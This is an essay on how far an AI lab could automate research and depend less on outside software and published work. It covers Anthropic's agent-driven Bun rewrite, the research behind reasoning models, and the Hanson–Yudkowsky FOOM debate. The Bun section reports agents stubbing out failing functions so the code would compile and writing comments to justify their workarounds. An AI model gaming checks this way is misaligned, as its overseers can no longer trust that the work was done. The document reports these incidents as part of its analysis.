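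Anthropic's post shows what such reports might contain. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Another company might count half of that compute as safety work, and adding the two companies' figures would then be misleading. Chan and colleagues warn about this problem. They also warn that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention.

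Researcher numbers could also mislead. The paper notes that human labour may become more valuable as AI improves, until AI can do everything. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it could dismiss everyone. AI systems might also do nearly all of the work while one human task, such as choosing the research direction, holds back the rest. Automating that task could greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics.

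The network-adjusted capital share, which appears in a footnote, is the metric that comes closest to the question of field automation. Chan and colleagues credit it to Trammell (2026). It would measure how far a process could sustain itself "without human labour anywhere in its supply chain". The ordinary capital share is compute spending divided by all R&D spending, so a lab that spends 80 of every 100 dollars on compute has a capital share of 80%. But part of those 80 dollars pays engineers at chip makers and cloud companies. If 30 of the 80 dollars end up as wages at suppliers, the network-adjusted share is 50%.

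This would count the vendor's engineers, whom Anthropic's index leaves out. But a version based only on payments would miss people whose work the lab gets for free, including academics who publish their results and volunteers who maintain open-source libraries. The lab might still slow down badly if they stopped.

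## Rewriting Bun in Rust: can a laboratory replace software built outside it?

A closed-off lab would have to maintain every outside tool it uses or write its own. In May 2026, AI agents at Anthropic translated Bun, a program of more than half a million lines, into Rust in 11 days. Much of the software that a training run needs is harder to replace than Bun, which was an unusually easy case.

### The software beneath a training run

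A researcher starting a training run might write a few hundred lines of Python describing the model and its data. A framework such as PyTorch or Google's JAX converts this code into mathematical operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, and works out how to adjust the model after each step. The framework calls fast versions of these operations from the chip maker's libraries, or uses a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to generate its own. A driver passes the instructions to the GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, while the operating system manages files, memory and network connections. Labs also run inference servers, which produce a model's answers quickly. They use these servers to answer customers and to train models by trial and error, in which the model generates answers and the lab scores them.

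| Layer | Examples | Who does most of the maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux | Employees of chip, cloud and software companies, with some volunteers |
| GPU drivers and libraries | CUDA | NVIDIA staff |
| Compilers | LLVM, Triton | Company engineers and academics for LLVM; OpenAI staff and chip-company engineers for Triton |
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | Meta staff for PyTorch, with engineers from chip and cloud companies; Google staff for JAX |
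| Inference servers | vLLM, SGLang | The university researchers who started them, now with company engineers |
| Developer tools | Git, Python, Bun | Volunteers and company-paid engineers for Git and Python; Anthropic staff for Bun |

Which software counts as outside depends on the lab. JAX is in-house for Google and outside for everyone else, and OpenAI's rivals use OpenAI's Triton whenever PyTorch generates GPU code with it. Maintainers also have different reasons to continue. NVIDIA sells more chips if PyTorch runs well on them, so its engineers will probably keep helping. A rival lab might decide that secrecy matters more than shared maintenance, and volunteers can stop at any time.

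Contributor counts are a poor guide to how much each group matters. A commit records an account name and an email address, which often don't reveal the contributor's employer. Counting contributors also gives someone who corrected a typo the same weight as someone who fixed a fault that would have stopped a thousand-GPU run. A better measure would identify the parts of each project that only one or two people understand, and who employs those people.

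### How Anthropic ported Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 and wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must make sure their program frees memory it no longer needs. Anthropic bought the company in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025) reports that the price was undisclosed. Anthropic ships Claude Code to users as a Bun program, so a fault in Bun can break one of Anthropic's main products.

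By the time of the port, Anthropic owned Bun and employed its creator. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he was tired of memory bugs, such as code that used memory after freeing it. The compiler for Rust, another low-level language, rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it. They would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features during that year, so the team would never have done it by hand.

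Sumner spent about three hours discussing with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more worked separately to look for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Sumner tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

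He ran about 50 of these workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. When the agents sorted out circular dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. After fixing those, they moved on to simple commands and then to Bun's full test suite. Two days after the first run on the team's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

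Sumner could check a million new lines of code because Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in. They are TypeScript programs that run on Bun and compare the results with the correct ones, so the same tests work on both the original and the rewrite. On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing about 1.39 million checks. He says the agents skipped or deleted none of them, and he confirmed himself that the tests were running.

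The work would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. This is a small sum for a frontier lab, and the port may have taken a larger share of Sumner's attention than of Anthropic's budget. He chose to convert everything at once and to copy the old structure closely. He then spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when they went wrong.

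The agents made mistakes that a person had to notice. Two minutes into the main translation, agents working in the same folder began running commands that hid or discarded one another's changes. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, until he had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The test machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. On Anthropic's scale of automation, the rewrite was AL4 at most, because a person supervised throughout.

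### What the tests missed

Bun passed all its tests on six platforms before Sumner merged the port on 14 May, yet he counts 19 regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One such line both checked a result and added a file to a list that Bun needs when a developer edits a running web page. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version that users get, so the feature worked for Bun's developers and broke for some users. Another regression came from a placeholder value left by an agent, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

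Outside evidence also suggests that the port works. Prisma, a database company, ran a test that made the old version of Bun leak memory. The old version passed 900 MiB at around the 96th repetition, while the Rust version stayed below about 118 MiB of sampled memory through 4,096 repetitions. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirmed that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version to users. Sumner reports that Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the change.

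These gains depend partly on how many faults the original had. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a reply to Sumner's account, Zig's creator Andrew Kelley writes that Sumner used to move fast on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results (Kelley, 2026). Sumner doesn't blame Zig for the bugs either, but points to Bun's unusual mix of memory that JavaScript cleans up automatically and memory that the programmer must manage. A port of a more carefully written program might remove fewer bugs and still introduce 19 new ones.

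### From a port to a new framework

The port didn't make Anthropic less dependent on outsiders. Bun used to need the Zig compiler, which its team had modified for its own use, and now needs the Rust compiler, which other people maintain. It still contains JavaScriptCore, the engine from Apple's Safari browser, along with Google's encryption library BoringSSL and the database SQLite. The agents translated the code that Anthropic already owned, but not these three components.

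Some programmers draw a much stronger conclusion. Willison quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote that Bun could now be "in probably any language they want in roughly a week or two". That may be true of Bun, but Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, thinks that to do the same, another team would need an engineer who knows the code very well, extremely strong tests and a large AI budget (*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*). A lab replacing outside software might have the budget but lack the engineer, because the people who know the code best work somewhere else.

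A lab that wants a new framework for a new kind of chip has no finished program to translate, though it can still check some of its work against existing software. It can train a small model with PyTorch on its old GPUs, repeat the training with the new framework, and compare the numbers at each step, allowing for rounding differences between the chips. But it has no working example of how fast the new software should be. If a training run reaches 40% of the chip's theoretical speed, the engineers don't know whether 60% is possible. Some faults also appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks, and testing for them takes chips away from research.

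The best argument that AI agents could do this anyway is that speed is easy to measure. Gergely quotes a comment by Hashimoto, who thinks Fable is best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". Agents could try thousands of versions of one matrix multiplication routine overnight and keep the fastest one that gave correct answers. A lab may therefore be able to replace individual routines well before it can replace a whole framework. A framework's designers must also guess which experiments researchers will want to run, and no test can score that guess in advance.

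Closed vendor code is harder still to replace, since there is no source code to translate. A lab can run NVIDIA's library on millions of inputs, record the outputs and use them to test its own version. These tests would show whether the new code was correct, but the lab would have to rediscover the techniques that make the original fast. It might also need details of the chip that the vendor hasn't published, and the library's licence might forbid disassembling it to find them. A lab that designs its own chips avoids these obstacles but must write and maintain all the software from the driver up.

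### Writing code and releasing it

The Bun rewrite is one project with a capable supervisor and an unreleased model. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied ordinary software developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, following more than 100,000 people on GitHub. They identified when each developer first used an AI tool from Microsoft's internal data and traces in public code, such as the configuration files that Claude Code reads. They matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because people who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They then compared how much each person's weekly output had changed from its average in the 11 weeks before adoption.

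The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with the paper's rounded totals.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 228% | 36% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that the developer supervises as they work | 741% | 109% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone on a task | 658% | 34% | 14% | Not estimated |
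| Total | About 1,600% | 180% | 50% | 30% |

Developers write far more code, but they release only a little more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to build. In their model, if the code reaching one stage increases by a factor m and human effort there stays the same, the stage's output increases by

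[θ·m^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the stage relies on incoming code rather than human effort, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%. Further gains would require faster human work or AI systems that could do that work.

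The totals from Demirer and colleagues add up gains from different groups of people, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The 30% also leaves out agents that work alone, which don't publish releases themselves, and includes only developers who had made releases before. Claude Code users released 29% more, while users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's supervised agent showed no clear increase. Busy periods could also lead people to try new tools, which would inflate the measured gains. To check this, the team looked at Docker, a tool for packaging software that contains no AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. This suggests that some of the measured gain in commits could come from the timing of adoption, but far from all of it.

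The people in the study adopted their tools by December 2025, before the models that translated Bun were available. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so a newer sample might show larger effects. But the new version of Bun took much longer to release than to write. The agents finished in 11 days, and Claude Code began using the result on 17 June. The public release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). It also contained many new features, so the port didn't cause the whole delay. Although agents had already taken over much of the reviewing, the team still wanted time to find faults.

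So an automated lab that wrote its own tools would need AI systems to review and release code as well as write it, since its engineers would be gone. Outside software may also fail to keep pace with a lab that accelerates. If a lab's research doubled in speed, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, while useful outside releases rose by 30%, the lab would receive about a third less outside software for each unit of progress. This assumes that releases are equally useful, which the paper gives some reason to doubt. New apps have become more common in most of the four app marketplaces it covers, but total use of new apps hasn't risen.

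### Keep, fork, rewrite or buy

A lab that depends on an outside tool has four options, each with a continuing cost.

| Option | Cost at the start | Continuing work | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using it | Almost none | Adapting to each new version | Outsiders write them; the lab installs them |
| Fork it (maintain a separate copy) | Low | Adding features and support for new chips | The lab adapts outside fixes or writes its own |
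| Rewrite it | High, but falling | All maintenance | The lab finds and fixes everything itself |
| Buy the maker | The price | Salaries, or AI systems able to replace the staff | The lab's new employees write them |

It usually makes sense for a lab to keep using an outside tool while outsiders maintain it. If they stopped, the lab would be left with ageing software, and an unfixed security hole could become urgent within days.

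A fork is easy to start, but it tends to drift further from the original over time. Google forked BoringSSL from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and when someone finds a security flaw in OpenSSL, Google's engineers must check whether BoringSSL has it too. A lab with thousands of agents could do these checks for many projects, as long as outsiders kept looking for flaws in the originals. If they stopped, the agents would have to look for flaws themselves.

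A rewrite changes which security holes exist and who has to find them. Sumner's team has carried out 11 rounds of AI security review since merging the port. It also runs a program day and night that feeds deliberately strange input to every part of Bun that reads files or code. The program's 100 billion attempts have led to about 15 proposed fixes, written by Claude and reviewed by people. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections where the compiler can't make its usual memory-safety checks, mostly because those sections deal with the remaining C and C++ libraries. A private rewrite would also lose the bug reports that millions of users send to the makers of a public tool.

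When a lab buys the company that makes a tool, it keeps the people who understand the code. Sumner wrote when he announced the sale that Bun had no revenue but enough money for more than four years. Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025. The analyst firm RedMonk describes Bun as "load bearing infrastructure" for AI companies and its commercial prospects before the sale as unclear. Labs may be able to buy open-source projects like this cheaply relative to how much they depend on them. Bun remains open source, so Anthropic now pays for a tool that competing coding agents such as OpenCode use for free.

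Chip maker NVIDIA is also buying a toolmaker. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets and maintains popular open-source libraries for using them (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). A lab that already relies on NVIDIA for chips and drivers will now also rely on it for some of the software that runs on them, although nothing changes technically on the day of the sale.

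Buying a supplier can make Cotra's test harder for a lab to pass, even though the lab needs the same amount of human work and depends on fewer outsiders. If Anthropic had fired its technical staff before it bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner's team would have kept maintaining Bun from outside. Now the team would be fired too, and Claude would have to do its work.

### Whether outside software is still human-built

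People outside the labs also use AI to write code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million GitHub commits by about 160,000 developers. Bun made heavier use of AI even before Anthropic bought it. Sumner wrote in December 2025 that over the previous several months, a Claude Code bot had had more changes accepted into Bun than any other account. His team mostly used it to fix bugs. For each bug, it wrote a test that failed on the old version and passed on the new one, and it replied to reviewers' comments.

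The labs' own models may already write some of the software that outsiders supply, which would make that supply less independent than it looks. Gergely reports that Fable was unavailable for a time in 2026 because of US government export controls. An interruption like that would slow outside maintainers who relied on the model, and therefore the labs that use their software. A lab with a better unreleased model doesn't have this problem, and Sumner did much of the port with a version of Fable that the public couldn't yet use.

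But AI could write 29% of functions, or even most of the changes to Bun, in a project that would still stall without people. The team's programmers decided which bugs the bot should work on and whether to accept its fixes. To measure how much these decisions matter, one could let a bot choose and accept its own changes to a copy of Bun for six months, then compare the number of regressions and unfixed security holes with those in the version people supervise.

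## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: what laboratories take from published research

Unlike a lab that loses a software library, a lab that stops receiving new research doesn't know what it is missing, because nobody can list the papers that other people would have written. The best evidence of what it would lose is what labs have taken from published work so far. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, are a good example. OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on several benchmarks.

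### What fed o1

In January 2022, Google researchers reported that language models solve more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt contains examples with the working shown. They called these written steps a chain of thought. Researchers at Stanford and Google then published STaR, a method in which a model attempts many problems and trains on the reasoning that led it to correct answers. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to improve the model's chain of thought.

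OpenAI clearly drew on the Google paper. It used the paper's term, and the lead author, Jason Wei, had by then moved to OpenAI, which lists him among the main contributors to o1. OpenAI therefore got the idea through him as well as through the paper. The link to STaR is weaker, because OpenAI didn't publish o1's training method in detail and we can only infer the link from the similarity.

### How quickly others followed

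OpenAI also hid o1's full chain of thought from users, so rivals couldn't simply copy it, but they knew the approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put far more effort into doing it too. Several labs released reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

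Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1. Epoch's figure for o1, 4 × 10²⁵, is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the extra training added little compute. The tenfold difference is therefore uncertain, and Epoch adds that many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the story is true, release dates overstate how long it took rivals to catch up.

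Biology offers a better-documented case. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and within seven months of AlphaFold 2's unveiling, a small academic team at the University of Washington built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its training techniques, which DeepMind published on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. RoseTTAFold still scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch's reading of a published chart. The academics may have used half as much compute as DeepMind.

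### The methods DeepSeek published

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method that it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. In reinforcement learning, the training program needs to judge whether an answer was better than expected. The usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do, and this network can be as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no second network. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker gives each answer a reward, and the program calculates

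advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, its advantage is about +1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek's other well-known method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model computes each new word from all the preceding text, and to do this quickly it stores long lists of numbers for every earlier word. With DeepSeek's method, published in May 2024, the model stores a short compressed list instead and recovers what it needs from that. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), this was one of the methods that let DeepSeek train V3, the model R1 was built on, in 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used 30.8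 million GPU-hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better, although some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

DeepSeek relied heavily on other people's work. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3 used 17 of them, only five of which DeepSeek had developed. The outside share may be larger, because companies tend to cite their own work.

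### Have closed labs used them?

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released for anyone to download in August 2025, are good evidence that a mostly closed lab uses outside research. The model card, OpenAI's technical description of the models, lists five components that are also in Barnett's catalogue. Two came from universities: RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a manageable size, and FlashAttention, which reduces the time chips spend moving data. OpenAI used an attention design from Google rather than DeepSeek's.

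It is much harder to find out whether closed models use DeepSeek's methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. Epoch AI argues that rich labs can copy poorer ones as easily as the reverse, especially when the poorer ones publish their models, and notes that big labs still follow the academic literature. The big labs have probably at least tried GRPO, since it is public and takes little compute to test, but this is an inference.

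| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used Google's chain-of-thought work | Documented | OpenAI's wording, and an author who joined it |
| OpenAI used STaR in o1 | Inferred | The methods look alike |
| DeepSeek used GRPO in R1 | Documented | DeepSeek's own paper |
| Anthropic rebuilt reasoning in two weeks | Hearsay | Word of mouth, via Epoch AI |
| OpenAI uses methods from universities | Documented, for gpt-oss | OpenAI's model card |
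| Closed models use GRPO or multi-head latent attention | Inferred | Both methods are public and save money |

### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI's main question is whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A poorer lab can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

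Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so labs with more compute can test more ideas, and they also pay researchers more. A shortage of compute may push a lab towards risky ideas that use less, but Epoch expects labs with less compute to invent more slowly, if anything. It points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, produced the modern language model, scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with size and data) and reasoning models.

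Replication helps both rich and poor labs, because researchers move between them in both directions and the rich labs can read the poor labs' papers. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them much research.

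Epoch thinks training on a rival's outputs, loosely called distillation, helps poorer labs the most. It calculates that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output were enough to teach smaller models much of R1's reasoning. Judging by Anthropic's accusations, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. It concludes that poorer labs probably can't fully make up for having less compute, though it doesn't rule this out.

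Distillation matters much less to the leading lab, which has no stronger model to learn from. If the leader closed itself off, it would lose papers and code but little help from distillation, while a follower that did the same could lose its main way of keeping up.

### Where the important algorithms came from

Barnett labels 29 of his 36 methods as coming from industry and 7 from academia. The academic ones include byte-pair encoding, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, and AdamW, a rule for updating the model during training. The list leaves out closed models and all later training, including GRPO, and it counts a small change the same as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models.

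Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without several well-known improvements to measure how much each contributes to training efficiency. Together the improvements gave less than a tenfold gain, whereas earlier researchers had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The gain from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer grew with scale. It was 29-fold in one of their comparisons and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at 2023 levels of compute.

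They also found a growing gain from the Chinchilla scaling law, which better balances model size and training data. This gain was a further 3.7-fold in 2023. If every doubling counts equally, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they can account for. That total is uncertain, since a 25% change in one measured difference moves it anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, but the two changes remain the largest part throughout that range.

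Gundlach and colleagues don't sort the gains by organisation, but both changes came from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. Academia therefore looks less important by size of gain than by number of methods. This undercounts its role in developing earlier ideas. University researchers invented the LSTM in the 1990s, and a group around the University of Montreal published the attention mechanism central to the Transformer three years before Google's Transformer paper. A University of Toronto student working at Google co-wrote that paper. Barnett's labels miss such contributions because he counts only the paper that introduced each method.

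The dependence on scale also affects what universities can discover. An idea may look modest on a few chips and turn out to be very valuable on thousands, so a large lab may gain more from a university's paper than the university could have predicted. According to Barnett, researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods he studied with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. But the compute used in such experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trend continues, the typical method in 2028 will take about 1,000 of these chips to develop, more than most university groups can get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, and that they might have looked for different ones if it had stopped.

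Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give a rough idea of how much shared progress contributes to model performance. They compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using each model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, its training compute, its developer and its release date. Efficiency gains common to all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Over the same period, the compute used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold. Measured in doublings, shared progress accounts for about a fifth of the combined gain from efficiency and compute. But the 7.5-fold gain is an average across developers, and it includes ideas that spread through hiring and ideas that several labs found separately, so publication probably supplied only part of it.

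This suggests that a closed-off lab could keep improving for some time by adding compute. If compute stopped growing, the lab would have to rely on algorithms, and the papers it was missing would matter more. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow in that case.

### Labs publish less

Laboratories may already have less published research from other labs to draw on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that public AI research fell across the field between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Journalists suggested that Google DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons. In June 2026, The Information described frontier companies as reducing the research they publish. It reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish more open research in response.

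A study by John Ioannidis's group at Stanford covers far more companies, but it measures only how much they have published, not whether they are publishing less. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that of 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion, 166 had never led a research paper. Only eight people at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 staff, had written five or more papers. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and it doesn't count blog posts and technical reports, as Xu (2026), in *Over half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper*, points out. Technical reports can contain a great deal, as DeepSeek's did.

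The reasons for secrecy seem likely to last. Xu quotes researchers who explain that AI companies, unlike drug companies, gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody pays Google to use it.

If leading labs share less, each depends more on its own staff, on academics, and on companies that still publish, many of which are Chinese. Secrecy also makes it less likely that the field could sustain progress when no single lab could, because that would require automated labs to share or sell their results.

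### Can AI agents do the academics' part?

Labs and universities share researchers as well as ideas. In the Stanford study, 38% of the company researchers who had written papers also held posts at universities or research institutes. If many labs automate and stop hiring, fewer students may train as researchers, and the supply of papers could fall a few years later. Automated labs would then need AI systems to produce the ideas that academics used to publish.

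Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One was about how to control a language model's persona, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles a model's training data. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics chips and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

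The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing cloud machines and wrote complete papers, and the researchers were impressed by how the agents read the literature. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the researchers' own, tested them on small or hand-made datasets, and given up when the tests failed. In the persona study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

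AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors, and the agents' own reviewer didn't accept a draft in any of 15 rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, labs could use their verdicts to train better agents, and the weakness might not last long. But both papers were poor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or would reject everything.

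Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and the model failed in similar ways. The sample is still tiny, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Stronger models have appeared since. Some AI-written papers have also passed blind review, including one at the main conference of a leading language-processing association in 2025. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. NeurIPS once gave the same submissions to two committees and found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

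The result matters less for research that a computer can score. By Barnett's classification, 13 of the 36 methods, including FlashAttention, are faster ways of getting the same mathematical result. An agent can check its own work on these, as with the matrix routines described earlier, so they may be the easiest part of what laboratories take from outside to automate. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that trial and error on narrow measures won't produce the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3 or o1. His example, from his own work, is a small set of instruction-following examples that unexpectedly made a model better at maths. He wrote this in 2025, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at much the same kind of work.

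Even two excellent papers wouldn't have demonstrated field automation. People chose the questions, and the agents could read everything that human researchers had published.

### Would the labs have found it anyway?

The main objection is that labs privately rediscover much of what others publish. If so, counting the outside methods in a model overstates how much the lab needed outsiders, because it would have found many of those methods itself a little later. R1 supports this view. After its release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

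If labs rediscover nearly everything, a closed-off lab would perform almost as well as an automated lab that still reads papers. The hypothetical lab described earlier made only 48 units without outside research and failed Cotra's test. If its agents rediscovered 30 of the 40 units it used to get from outside, it would make 78 and pass. But this works only if the rediscoveries are a by-product of research the agents were already doing. If they needed extra compute and agents, the lab's own output would fall below 48 units.

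The known cases of fast replication also support the objection less than they seem to. The other labs built their reasoning models after OpenAI announced that the approach worked, and the University of Washington team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2. Anthropic's two-week effort, if the story is right, also followed an announcement. A closed-off lab wouldn't hear such announcements from human researchers elsewhere, so it would have to decide on its own which of many unproven ideas deserved a large training run.

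In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a scaling rule that favoured larger models over more data, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 a developer still following the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. A lab that never saw DeepMind's paper might therefore have gone on wasting most of its compute. However, outsiders don't know which rule each lab was using, and OpenAI may have found the mistake privately before DeepMind published.

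An evaluator with access to a lab's records could check how common this is by listing the outside methods in the lab's latest model and counting how many appeared in its internal notes before the outside paper came out. The count wouldn't reveal any method, but the evaluator might still need the lab's permission to release it. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what such evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

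## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outgrow the rest

A lab that didn't need outside ideas might pull away from everyone else. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing about this in 2008. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on LessWrong, they argued mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias and debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011.

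Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", by which he meant a "fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which "fast" means weeks or hours, and the AI could soon develop technology that would take people decades. Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast but doubts that one project would leave everyone else behind. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's post, quotes Hanson's view that in the next few centuries the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, may start doubling every few months.

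They also disagreed about evidence, at a time when neither could observe an AI system that did research. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to connect his theory to the historical record. In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky replied that he would need a close fit to history to predict a doubling time, but not to ask whether AI progress would fall within the narrow range that allows a gradual takeoff.

### Hanson: a project gets most of its progress from others

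During the debate Hanson reposted parts of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which criticises futurists for imagining colonies, factories and software that need almost nothing from anyone else. They pictured self-sufficient settlements in space, for example, though one in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants it. He saw the idea of a takeover by one small research group as another example. A takeover would require that progress in the group's field depend only on advances in that field, and that the group keep producing those advances at will. In the economy he observed, innovation in each place depended on innovation everywhere else. A group that cuts itself off may become more capable over time, but he expected a group that trades to stay far ahead of it.

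His argument, pieced together from 2008 and his later writing, has three premises:

1. A system that does most mental tasks well needs a great many good parts, so there is no single place to improve it.
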